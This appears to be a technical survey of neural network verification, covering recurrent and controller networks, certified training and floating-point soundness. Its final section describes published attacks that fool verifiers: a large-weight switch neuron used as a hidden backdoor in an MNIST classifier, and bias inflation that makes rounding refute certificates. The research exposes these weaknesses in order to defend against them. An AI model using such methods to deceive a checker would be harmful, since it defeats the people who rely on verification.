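Müller and colleagues compared Craft with SemiSDP, the most precise earlier method for these networks, on the first 100 MNIST test images. The table gives the number of images that each method proved robust. The number of images on which no projected gradient descent attack succeeded is an upper limit on how many could be proved robust.

| Neurons | Pixel change | Survived attack | SemiSDP | Craft | SemiSDP time | Craft time |
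|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.01 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 402 s | 1.0 s |
| 40 | 0.05 | 70 | 18 | 36 | 196 s | 17 s |
| 87 | 0.01 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 1,388 s | 1.4 s |
| 87 | 0.05 | 75 | 24 | 30 | 600 s | 16 s |

Craft was about 400 and 1,000 times faster than SemiSDP for the small perturbation and about 11 and 38 times faster for the larger one. It still left more than half of the surviving images undecided at 0.05 on the 87-neuron network. SemiSDP couldn't handle networks with more than 87 neurons, while Craft also ran on an 800-neuron convolutional network for CIFAR-10, where it proved 29 images robust out of at most 32.

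The researchers also tested Craft with parts of the method switched off. On the 87-neuron network at 0.05, boxes alone reached containment for every image but proved nothing. Without the deliberate enlargement, Craft reached containment for only half of the images and proved 9 instead of 30. Craft proved none when the researchers accepted only descriptions that lay inside their predecessors, which rules out most of the tightening.

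The researchers also trained an equilibrium network to advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Craft split the input region into boxes and, for boxes covering 82.8% of the region, proved that the network gives the same recommendation throughout each box.

Craft also works on ordinary numerical programs that converge. For a program that approximates square roots, with inputs from 16 to 20, standard loop analysis gives [3.738, 4.520], while the true range is about [4, 4.472]. With inputs from 16 to 25, standard analysis gives no upper limit, whereas Craft finds a finite range after 18 steps.

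All these proofs concern the exact fixed point. A deployed network stops iterating when successive values are close enough, so its output differs slightly from the output in the proof. Craft is also not guaranteed to succeed even when the network converges, because the approximation errors may grow faster than the step shrinks them.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. If the sequence length is known, an analyser can unroll the network into a feed-forward one with a copy of the recurrent layer for each step. The unrolled network needs no loop analysis, but approximation errors pass through the same weights at every step.

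A simple model shows how fast this can go wrong. Suppose each step adds an error e and multiplies the existing error by w. After m steps, the total is

e(1 + w + w² + … + wᵐ⁻¹).

If w is 0.5, this never exceeds 2e. If w is 1.1, it is about 11e after 8 steps and 164e after 30.

The alternative is to find an invariant for the hidden state. For a network with one hidden neuron, h ← ReLU(h/2 + x), where every x lies in [−1, 1] and h starts at 0, the interval [0, 2] is an invariant. If h is in [0, 2], then h/2 + x is at most 2, so the next h is in [0, 2] as well. Because h starts in this interval, checking a single step covers sequences of every length. Unrolling gives tighter bounds for short sequences, [0, 1] after one step and [0, 1.5] after two, but it requires a separate analysis for each length.

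Yuval Jacoby, Clark Barrett and Guy Katz developed this idea in 2020. Their method infers bounds on the hidden state and uses them to reduce the recurrent network to a feed-forward one, which an existing verifier can analyse. The reduced network doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. Zhang and Xu (2026) write in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* that unrolling scales poorly because the network grows with every step, while invariant inference scales better but its approximations may be too loose to give a conclusive result.

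In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) unroll the network and split selected unstable neurons into cases. They process early steps first, since tightening an early bound also tightens the later ones. For each of 50 images, they increased the perturbation radius until linear bounds failed to prove robustness, then checked whether splitting could prove it at that radius. The table shows for how many of the 50 images splitting succeeded in each case, using networks with 64 hidden neurons that read CIFAR-10 images as sequences.

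| Steps | Rescued, ReLU | Rescued, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 30 |
| 12 | 26 | 15 |
| 24 | 12 | 11 |
| 32 | 12 | 4 |

The number of splits was limited, so each split offset a smaller share of the error as the sequence grew. The test uses only the first radius where linear bounds fail, so the decline doesn't measure how robustness itself changes with length.

Zhang and Xu avoid explicit unrolling with hybrid zonotopes, in which some noise terms can only be −1 or 1. Such a term can select one of the two pieces of a ReLU, so a hybrid zonotope can represent the network's possible states exactly. The number of these terms grows with the number of unstable neurons at each step. To keep the computation feasible, the method can limit these terms and use convex relaxations for the remaining neurons. It also works backwards, finding the initial states that lead to a given target after a fixed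 number of steps.

### Networks that steer physical systems

A controller network takes the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, as input and outputs an action. The machine's physics then determine a new state, which becomes the network's next input. Bounded-time reachability analysis follows this loop for a fixed period. The analyser bounds the controller's output over the current set of states, computes every state the physics allow until the controller acts again, and repeats these steps until the period ends. If none of the computed sets contains an unsafe state, the machine stays safe throughout the period.

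Separate bounds on the state and the action can make a stable system look unstable. Suppose each step updates x to x + 0.5u and the controller always chooses u = −x, so each step halves x. If x lies in [−1, 1], then so does u, and interval arithmetic gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the new x. After ten steps the computed interval is about 58 times as wide as at the start, although the true range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original width.

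Linear bounds keep the relation between x and u. If the analyser proves that u is within 0.1 of −x for every x in [−1, 1], then the new x is within 0.05 of x/2 and therefore lies in [−0.55, 0.55]. The interval [−1, 1] maps into itself, so it is an invariant, and x stays within it forever.

Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, stress that reachability tools that cover a fixed period don't readily guarantee safety for unlimited time. But if a system provably enters a safe invariant set before the period ends, it remains safe afterwards.

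Harapanahalli and colleagues check whether a box is invariant in continuous time. On the face where a coordinate is at its upper limit, that coordinate must not be increasing, and on the opposite face it must not be decreasing. A box in 8 coordinates has 16 faces on which to bound the motion, and they get all 16 bounds from a single evaluation of a larger system that tracks the lower and upper limits together. If a box fails the check, a slanted box obtained by changing coordinates may pass.

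A related problem is to find, without fixing a controller, the states from which some permitted action can keep the system safe forever. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (2026) applies interval analysis to this problem for machines whose physics are partly modelled by a network. It reduces the infinite number of possible actions to a finite number of representative ones.

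### The 2026 competition for control systems

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify computer-controlled physical systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks for neural network controllers and four participating tools. The aim is to show what the tools can do, and the organisers don't rank them.

In one benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every tenth of a second. A verification tool has to prove that, for a range of initial positions and speeds, the distance between them stays above 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed for five seconds. CORA, which represents sets with a curved generalisation of zonotopes, proved this in 3.2 seconds.

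CORA reported results for 23 queries from the 12 benchmarks. It proved 14, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. To establish a violation, it looks for one in ordinary simulations, then repeats the run with guaranteed bounds because simulations can contain numerical errors. One of the 14 proofs, for balancing a pole on a cart, covers only 40% of the width of each of the four initial ranges the benchmark specifies, and so less than 3% of the initial set's volume.

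CORA could not decide the query for a spacecraft docking over 40 seconds because the set it computed grew too large, even though the simulated runs looked stable. The controller has only two hidden layers of 256 neurons. As in the small example above, repeated steps enlarged a set that should stay bounded.

Training made a large difference on a navigation benchmark in which a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. CORA took 412 seconds and repeated splitting to handle a controller with standard training, but 2.3 seconds and no splitting for one of the same size trained using whole sets of states.

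Branch and bound can also help with control systems. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a verifier called CLIPPER on 12 instances from the 2025 competition. CLIPPER solved two that CORA left undecided, an aircraft model with 12 state variables and a rotating body with 6. Another tool, immrax, also solved both but took four to six times as long. CORA was faster on some of the smaller systems. These tests replace continuous motion with separate time steps, so a proof covers only the simplified system, not what the real one does between steps.

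### State-space models at every length

State-space models such as Mamba process long sequences with a hidden state of fixed size. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, prove bounds for them that hold at every sequence length. They study a single number in the hidden state, which changes according to

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − Aₜ)cₜ.

Both Aₜ and cₜ depend on the input. Aₜ always lies between 0 and 1, so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and cₜ. If h starts in [−M, M] and every cₜ lies in that interval, h stays there. The interval is therefore an invariant, and finding it requires no iteration or widening. Interval arithmetic gives M, starting from bounded values because each block of the model first normalises its input.

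The main theorem compares two runs with slightly different inputs. Aₜ depends on a timescale, which determines how quickly the state forgets. Suppose that the timescales of the two runs differ by at most a factor e^ρ at each step and that their values of cₜ differ by at most η. Humphries and Midgley show that the two values of Aₜ then differ by at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − Aₜ). The gap d between the states therefore satisfies

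dₜ ≤ Aₜdₜ₋₁ + (1 − Aₜ)E, where E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

This is again a weighted average. If both runs start from the same state in [−M, M], the gap never exceeds E. For M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, this limit is 0.21. The researchers also construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to 0.10 under the same conditions, so no bound based only on M, η and ρ could be much more than twice as tight.

An earlier bound by Cao and colleagues grows in proportion to the sequence length unless the timescale has a positive lower limit. In one trained model, the best lower limit that Humphries and Midgley could prove was about 10⁻²¹, which is too small to be useful.

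The new bound doesn't get worse with length, but it is very loose for whole blocks of a model. For two small models trained on one day of financial order data, the bounds on how far a block's output can move were more than 100,000 times the largest changes that attacks produced. The theorem for a single number is nearly tight, so most of the looseness probably comes from other steps, such as using interval arithmetic to bound the quantities that feed into the theorem.

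### Text generation

None of these results directly covers text generation, which is a loop. A language model scores every possible next token (a word or part of one), chooses a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A length limit usually ensures that the loop ends.

Choosing a token can remove uncertainty in a way that feeding back a number can't. Suppose a prompt may vary within some set and the model always picks the highest-scoring token. If an analyser proves that the same token scores highest for every prompt in the set, the new token is known exactly and only the prompt remains uncertain. Proving that a 100-token answer stays the same then takes 100 robustness proofs, each for a longer text than the last.

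If one of these proofs fails, the analyser has to follow every token that might score highest. With two candidates at each step, 100 steps lead to about 10³⁰ possible texts. Merging the candidates into one box avoids this growth, but the box also contains points that correspond to no token. Random sampling is harder still to analyse, because a softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any text is possible unless the system excludes unlikely tokens. A useful guarantee would then have to bound probabilities or hold for every text.

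Humphries and Midgley's invariant would still apply if a state-space model read its own output, because it holds for any sequence of inputs. Their limit on the gap between two runs would be much less useful, because once the runs produce different tokens, their inputs may no longer be close, and η and ρ can become large. The invariant bounds the hidden state in both runs, but it doesn't determine which text the model produces.

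## Fitting the analyser to the program, or the network to the analyser

When bounds are too loose, a developer can improve the analyser or change the system it analyses. Astrée's developers could only improve the analyser, but researchers who verify neural networks can also train the network so that its bounds are tight.

### How Astrée lost its false alarms

*A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) describes fitting Astrée to one family of control programs, of the kind found in fly-by-wire systems and nuclear plants. A tool generates most of the C code from block diagrams drawn by control engineers. Each program repeatedly reads its inputs, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next clock tick. The main program had 132,000 lines and about 10,000 global variables.

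The analyser they started from raised 1,200 false alarms on this program. To refine it, they chose a program from the family that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could assume that every alarm was false. They picked an alarm, worked backwards through the code by hand to find where the analysis had lost information, and repaired the analyser. If the existing domains could express the missing fact, they made a transformer more precise or changed the widening; otherwise, they added a domain. Then they ran the analyser again. One repair typically removed dozens or even hundreds of alarms, because the same patterns recur in the code and one loss of information causes many alarms further on.

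The table gives some of the patterns, with simple numbers for illustration.

| Pattern in the code | Result with intervals | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A counter that rises at most once per clock tick | Possible overflow | A clock domain, which compares the counter with the number of ticks |
| X := 0.9·X + 5, repeated | No upper limit on X | Widening thresholds such as 10, 100 and 1,000 |
| X := X − 0.2·X, with X in [0, 1] | X in [−0.2, 1] | Algebra that first rewrites the right side as 0.8·X |
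| B := (X = 0), then 1/X only if B is false | Possible division by zero | Decision trees, which keep separate facts for B true and B false |
| A digital filter | No limit on the output | An ellipsoid domain |

The threshold 100 works in the second row because one more pass gives at most 0.9 × 100 + 5 = 95, so the interval stops growing. The clock domain works because the machine can run only for a limited time, which limits the number of ticks.

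The filters needed a domain of their own. Each step computes aX − bY + t, where Y is the previous value of X and t is an input of size at most T. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.7, interval arithmetic can multiply the range by 2.2 at every step. But consider

Q = X² − aXY + bY².

If t is 0, one step multiplies Q by exactly b. When a² < 4b, √Q behaves like a length, so the input adds at most T to it. Once √Q is at most T/(1 − √b), it therefore stays there. For T = 1, this keeps X between −13.8 and 13.8. (The actual domain also allows for rounding.)

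After these repairs, 11 alarms remained, and only 3 on some versions of the program. The analysis took 1 hour 40 minutes on an ordinary computer of the time, or 40 minutes when the team kept only the groups of variables for which octagons had proved useful. The number of alarms matters because people have to check each one. Blanchet and colleagues estimate that a 5% rate of false alarms on a few hundred thousand lines would require several person-years of manual proof.

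### The same loop for a network

To refine a network analyser in this way, an engineer would first need alarms known to be false. The control program's alarms were known to be false because it had run for ten years without an error. But when a network analyser cannot decide a robustness query, a real adversarial example may exist, and finding out can take a long branch-and-bound search.

The engineer would then need to find a fixable cause of the imprecision. Neurons, unlike the filters and counters in control code, have no documented purpose, and the loss of precision is usually spread over many of them. Branching rules can estimate which neuron loosens a bound most, but this only identifies a neuron to split in that query and doesn't reveal a pattern that someone could design an abstract domain for.

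Singh and colleagues describe ProFIt, a method for interpreting successful proofs. It projects the abstract shapes onto single neurons, keeps the parts that matter most to the proof, and interprets each one. In normally trained networks, these parts often depend on input features that make no sense to a person. But ProFIt explains successful proofs, and the engineer needs to know what a failed proof was missing.

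A repair would also have to still work after retraining. A new version of a control program comes from the same code generator and contains the same patterns, but if training starts again from different random weights, a neuron in the new network may not have the same function as the neuron in that position in the old one. Incremental analysis, which Singh and colleagues also cover, saves time by reusing work across similar networks, such as those produced by repeated small repairs.

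The practice of designing domains for shared operations does carry over to these networks. Zonotopes and linear bounds suit affine maps and ReLUs whatever the weights are, just as the ellipsoid domain suits a filter whatever its coefficients are, within limits. Any further gain has to come from the particular weights, which the network's developer is free to change as long as the network still classifies well. Blanchet and colleagues had less freedom, because industrial rules prevented them from requesting even a change to a library function that would have made the code easier to analyse.

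### Training on bounds

Certified training puts the analyser inside the training loop. For each training image, the basic version does the following:

1. Take the box of all images within ε of the original and propagate it through the network with interval arithmetic.
2. At the output, compute a lower bound mₖ on the margin between the correct class and each rival class k.
3. Put these bounds into the usual training loss, which gives log(1 + Σₖ e^(−mₖ)). The loss falls as the margins rise, so this value is at least as large as the loss on any image in the box.
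4. Differentiate this value with respect to the weights and move the weights in the direction that lowers it.

Ordinary training software can do the last step because the bounds are a formula in the weights, made of sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs.

A variant of the running example shows what this does. Let

f = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) + ReLU(x1 − w·x2),

and suppose we want to prove that f never exceeds 3. For every w between 0 and 1, the true maximum is 2, but the interval bound is 2(1 + w). The worst-case margin is therefore 1 − 2w, which is −1 at w = 1. The loss there is 1.31 and its slope is 1.46, so a training step of rate 0.5 reduces w to 0.27. The margin is now 0.46 and intervals prove the property.

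The step made the network easier to analyse without changing the true maximum, but it also made f depend much less on x2. If a classifier needed information in x2, its accuracy would fall.

Training a real network on intervals has to increase the perturbation size ε gradually, because intervals are enormous in a deep network with random weights. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) recount in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the original method raised ε from zero over hundreds of passes through the data. Better initial weights and extra normalisation layers later shortened this phase. The trained networks also differ internally. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) found in *CTBENCH* that an MNIST network trained on intervals had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained on adversarial examples.

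### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether tighter bounds, which prove more about a fixed network, are also better for training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, they trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bounds, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3. They scored each kind's tightness by how many images it could prove robust on a normally trained network as the perturbation grew.

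| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | Yes | Yes |
| hBox (zonotopes with interval bounds at unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% | No | Yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | No | No |
| Zonotopes | 3.00 | 69.8% | Yes | No |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 3.36 | 70.2% | No | No |

Intervals did best in five of the six combinations of data set and network tested. In the sixth, CROWN-IBP was ahead by 0.7 points.

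hBox must have done worse than intervals because gradient descent led it to worse weights. Its bounds are strictly tighter than interval bounds on every network, so with the same weights it can certify every image that intervals can. With a perfect optimiser, it could therefore never do worse.

Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons, which correspond to the last two columns. One is discontinuity, meaning that DeepPoly's bounds can jump when the weights change slightly, as they did earlier when the input box shrank. For the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 with x in [−1, 1], the lower bound is 1 when w is just below 0 and close to 0 when w is just above it, although the true minimum is 1 in both cases. The gradient on either side doesn't reflect this jump, so a small training step can sharply increase the loss.

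The other reason is sensitivity, or how the output bounds change as the weights change. Suppose training moves the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient. With intervals, the output bounds are piecewise linear in δ. The ReLU rule for zonotopes uses the slope u/(u − l), a fraction that depends on the weights, and later layers add and multiply these fractions. For three affine layers with 100 neurons each, Jovanović and colleagues calculate that the resulting polynomials could have degree up to 60,000. A loss computed from such bounds can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

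The pattern in the table fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, since the five kinds of bounds differ in several ways. The researchers also tried to repair the faulty relaxations, but fixing one property often damaged another, and none of the modified versions beat intervals.

*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* tests this more directly by keeping the bounds and changing only the loss. It replaces the loss at the current weights with the average loss over small random changes to those weights. This average is continuous and has shallower local dips. On a small MNIST network with a pixel change of 0.1, ordinary training gave a certified accuracy of 91.2% with intervals and 90.0% with DeepPoly. With smoothing, certified accuracy fell to 87.0% with intervals and rose to 91.5% with DeepPoly.

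With smoothing, DeepPoly also beat intervals in the other three settings tested, which supports the proposed causes. But for the larger perturbations, ordinary interval training still did best, reaching 77.2% on MNIST against 74.3% with smoothing. The smoothed method estimates the gradient from a limited number of random samples, which may explain part of the gap.

With a form of smoothing that takes less compute, DeepPoly reached a certified accuracy of 59.3% on a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters, three points more than the best interval-based method on the same network. Standard accuracy was also two points higher. CNN7, the network used in most benchmarks, has about 17 million parameters, and computing DeepPoly bounds for it at every training step still takes too much compute.

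### Mixing attacks with intervals

Intervals are easy to optimise, but training with them favours weights that give tight bounds so strongly that accuracy drops. The true worst-case loss is at least the loss on an adversarial example found by an attack and at most the interval loss. Current methods train on a value between these two, which weakens the preference for tight bounds.

MTL-IBP uses a weighted average,

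(1 − α)·(loss under attack) + α·(interval loss).

SABR runs an attack, then propagates a much smaller box around the point it finds, inside the original box. TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest, so that the intervals' overestimates and the attack's underestimates partly cancel.

None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound. This doesn't affect the final certificate, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately, but it makes verification more work. In figures that Kaulen and colleagues collect for an MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10, quickly computed bounds proved 51% of the test images robust, and branch and bound proved 63%.

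The weight α controls the trade-off. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, reduced α from 0.05 to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Standard accuracy rose as α fell, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply once the intervals had too little influence.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already been trained on adversarial examples. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the new network to keep its last hidden layer close to the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original, and adds the interval loss.

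The teachers are accurate but almost impossible to certify. Given up to 600 seconds per image, a verifier certified one CC-Dist teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and its student on 64.4%.

### Accuracy in 2026

Perturbation sizes below are in brightness steps of 1/255. ImageNet64 is a reduced-size version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes.

| Images | Change per pixel | Ordinary training, standard accuracy | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
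|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.3% | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.3% | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 48.0% | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | 40.3% (adversarial training) | CC-Dist | 28.6% | 14.1% |

SortNet is an older design that isn't a ReLU network. All the others use CNN7. The figures for ordinary training, which come from Mao and colleagues, are also for CNN7. The best certified accuracies in their 2025 benchmark were 64.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 27.7% on TinyImageNet.

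Much of the apparent progress comes from tuning. Kaulen and colleagues systematically searched the settings of several methods and compared the full range of trade-offs each can reach. They obtained the TinyImageNet record above with MTL-IBP, a method from 2024. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, retuned interval training without attacks reached 35.4%, within half a point of AD-CERT. They conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled.

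They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the test images, which they followed to keep their results comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images, the trade-offs on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse. Most published figures are therefore somewhat too high as estimates for new images, although each proof still holds for the image it covers.

### Where the accuracy goes

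The loss of accuracy could come from the verifier, from training a network so that its robustness can be proved, or from robustness itself. Melis and colleagues report enough about their teacher and student networks to roughly separate these causes. All the networks in the table use the CNN7 design.

| Images and change | Ordinary: standard | Teacher: standard | Teacher: under attack | AD-CERT: standard | AD-CERT: under attack | AD-CERT: certified |
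|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 93.8% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3% | 88.7% | 72.4% | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3% | 73.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0% | 46.8% | 33.2% | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

Judging by accuracy under attack, even a perfect verifier would raise these networks' certified accuracy by at most 3.3 points, and by less than one point at a perturbation size of 8/255.

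Making the network provable lowers accuracy much more. Compared with the teacher, standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by 9.5 points at 2/255 and by 20 points at 8/255, while accuracy under attack falls by only 4 to 5 points.

The remaining difference, between ordinary training and the teacher, is 2.6 points at 2/255 and 18 points at 8/255. This roughly measures the accuracy lost to robustness itself, but adversarial training may not find the best robust network either, so the unavoidable loss could be smaller.

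Part of the accuracy lost in making networks provable comes from using intervals during training. The theorem of Baader and colleagues shows that intervals do not make this loss unavoidable at a fixed radius, but training may not find the networks that the theorem proves exist. In the smoothing experiment, switching to tighter bounds recovered about three percentage points of certified accuracy on a smaller network.

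At 8/255, the ReLU design may also matter. SortNet, which limits by construction how fast its outputs can change, beats AD-CERT by 4.5 points in certified accuracy and is slightly more accurate on unperturbed images. At least those 4.5 points of the shortfall can't be due to the property, since SortNet is certified for the same one. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this perturbation size.

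Some images may be hard to classify robustly. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on the 10,000 MNIST test images with a pixel change of 0.3. All six failed on 452 of the images, when almost no such images would be expected if the networks failed independently. All six were trained with the help of intervals, so they could share a weakness. However, the best adversarially trained network in the same benchmark, which was trained without intervals, also failed on about 500 images under attack. If these are largely the same images as the 452, better analysers and training methods will recover few of them.

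## Keeping the analysis sound in practice

A certified accuracy is only as reliable as the verifier that computes it. The soundness proofs in earlier sections concern formulas over real numbers, but verifiers and networks run as code on computers that round numbers. A verifier can report an invalid proof because of rounding, an incorrect rule or a programming error.

### Addition depends on the order

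A computer keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. With three decimal digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, so

(100 + 0.4) − 100 = 0, but (100 − 100) + 0.4 = 0.4.

The 32-bit floating-point format that many networks use has 24 binary digits of precision, or about seven decimal digits. In this format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216.

A neuron with 1,000 inputs adds 1,000 products, and the formula Ax + b doesn't specify the order. The software library that runs the network sets the order, which may differ on another processor. *TAO* (2025) lists other causes of variation, such as merging several operations into one step and scheduling parallel work differently. The same weights can therefore give slightly different functions on different machines. Some systems remove this variation, but they run more slowly.

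Rounding can also make an abstract transformer unsound even if it is sound for real numbers. For inputs in [l, u], the interval rule for an increasing function g returns [g(l), g(u)]. The activation SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is increasing over the real numbers, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that its 32-bit version sometimes falls as x rises. An input between l and u can then produce an output slightly outside [g(l), g(u)], so a sound analyser has to widen the interval a little.

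Program analysers must also account for rounding, but the C code that Astrée analyses lists every operation in order, and a suitable compiler preserves that order. A network file usually leaves the exact operations and their order to the library that runs the network.

### Rounding outward

An analyser can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 then gives [100, 101], which contains the true sum. Program analysers have long worked this way. Solvers for constraints on real numbers have too, as Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*.

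Outward rounding alone doesn't cover the network's rounding. If the analyser computes (100 − 100) + 0.4, it gets exactly [0.4, 0.4], but a network that adds in the other order outputs 0. The analyser therefore needs a separate allowance for the network. For a sum of n products, the rounding error is at most about

n·u·(|w1x1| + … + |wnxn|),

where u is the largest relative error of one operation, about 0.00000006 in the 32-bit format. This bound holds for every order of addition, apart from overflow and numbers too close to zero for the format.

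Miné developed a similar method for program analysis in 2004. It treats each computer operation as the exact operation plus a small unknown error. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, note that DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding this way, but most verifiers at the time did not.

The allowance still depends on how the network computes its sums. Winograd convolution, for example, saves time by combining inputs and weights before multiplying them, which produces different intermediate values and larger errors. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend specifying, for every sound verifier, which implementations its proofs cover.

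### Counterexamples to verified networks

Jia and Rinard showed that the problem arises in practice by attacking MIPVerify, a verifier that translates a query into an optimisation problem with whole-number variables and passes it to a commercial solver. MIPVerify is decision complete in exact arithmetic.

They took 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, then used the verifier to find the point in the permitted set where the network came closest to an error. From there, they tried random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel until the running network changed its answer.

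They repeated this for five implementations of convolution, making 320 cases, and found counterexamples in 82. These included 32 of the 64 cases that used Winograd convolution and 50 of the 256 that used the other four implementations.

The attack refutes proofs for the darkened images, which lie extremely close to the limit of what MIPVerify can prove, but not for the original images. Loose bounds like CROWN's give some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. However, when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, they made CROWN issue a false proof.

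An attacker who designs the network can cause much larger errors. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built a neuron whose largest value is ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, the network adds the 1 last and gets 1, but the verifier's solver adds the numbers in another order, rounds away the 1 and gets 0. The neuron therefore works as a switch that the verifier treats as always off.

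Zombori and colleagues tested 8,500 combinations of ω and another weight, and MIPVerify reported a false proof every time with each of three solvers. A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to notice, but the attacker can spread it over 20 layers with weights of about 6.5 each. The switch can also serve as a backdoor in an ordinary MNIST classifier. In their example, the backdoor activates when the top left pixel, which is black in every MNIST image, is brighter than 0.05. Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

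A verifier with error-free code can fail in the same way. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, who formally proved its code correct. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic never rounds. It certifies an input if the margin between the top class and every other class exceeds L·ε, where L limits how fast that margin can change and ε is the radius in Euclidean distance.

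Murray found counterexamples on all three networks tested, even though this check usually overestimates how much the margin can change, which might have been enough to cover the network's rounding errors. The counterexamples' radii ranged from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 for 32-bit networks, and from about 0.0004 to 0.009 for 16-bit versions of the same networks.

A search found no counterexamples for ordinary test images at the usual radii, which are over 0.1. Murray then changed the MNIST network by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and L stays the same because it doesn't depend on biases. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large numbers make rounding errors about a million times bigger.

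The altered network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000. But for 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

Rounding is therefore unlikely to invalidate many proofs for ordinary 32-bit networks at ordinary radii, but it becomes a serious problem if the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier.

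### What allowing for rounding costs

Tsao and Talbot explain that PyRAT accounts for rounding only when it runs on an ordinary processor, and repeatedly switching the rounding direction there is slow. The version for graphics processors doesn't account for rounding because it relies on the PyTorch library, in which a program can't set the rounding direction.

They tested several verifiers on nine queries from SAT ReLU, the competition benchmark that encodes logical formulas, with five minutes per query. They switched off the attacks that verifiers normally run first to find counterexamples. PyRAT decided one query on a CPU. On a GPU it reported three proofs, two of them false. α,β-CROWN reported false proofs for the same two queries, at least on a CPU.

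These queries are unusually sensitive to rounding. A counterexample must consist of exact zeros and ones, and it lies on the boundary of the output condition, so even the smallest error can hide it. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN answered the whole benchmark correctly with its attacks switched on.

Graphics processors can round outward if the software supports it. Tsao and Talbot's solver JET does so, and it gave no wrong answers in this test. But it decided only two of the nine queries, partly because it uses plain intervals.

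Allowing for rounding also makes the analysis less precise. Murray tested GPUPoly, which runs on graphics processors and allows for rounding, on five image classifiers. In the 32-bit format, it could certify almost nothing on four of them. Even after Murray reduced the rounding allowance below what soundness requires, GPUPoly lost most of its certificates on three.

The random network from the section on linear bounds shows how a tiny allowance can grow. If each layer has 1,000 neurons and the values reach at most R, the absolute products at one neuron add up to about 25R. The allowance for rounding is then

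1,000 × 0.00000006 × 25R = 0.0015R.

If the analyser passes this through later layers with interval arithmetic, each layer multiplies it by 25, so after three more layers it is about 23R. Real rounding errors partly cancel, so they stay far smaller.

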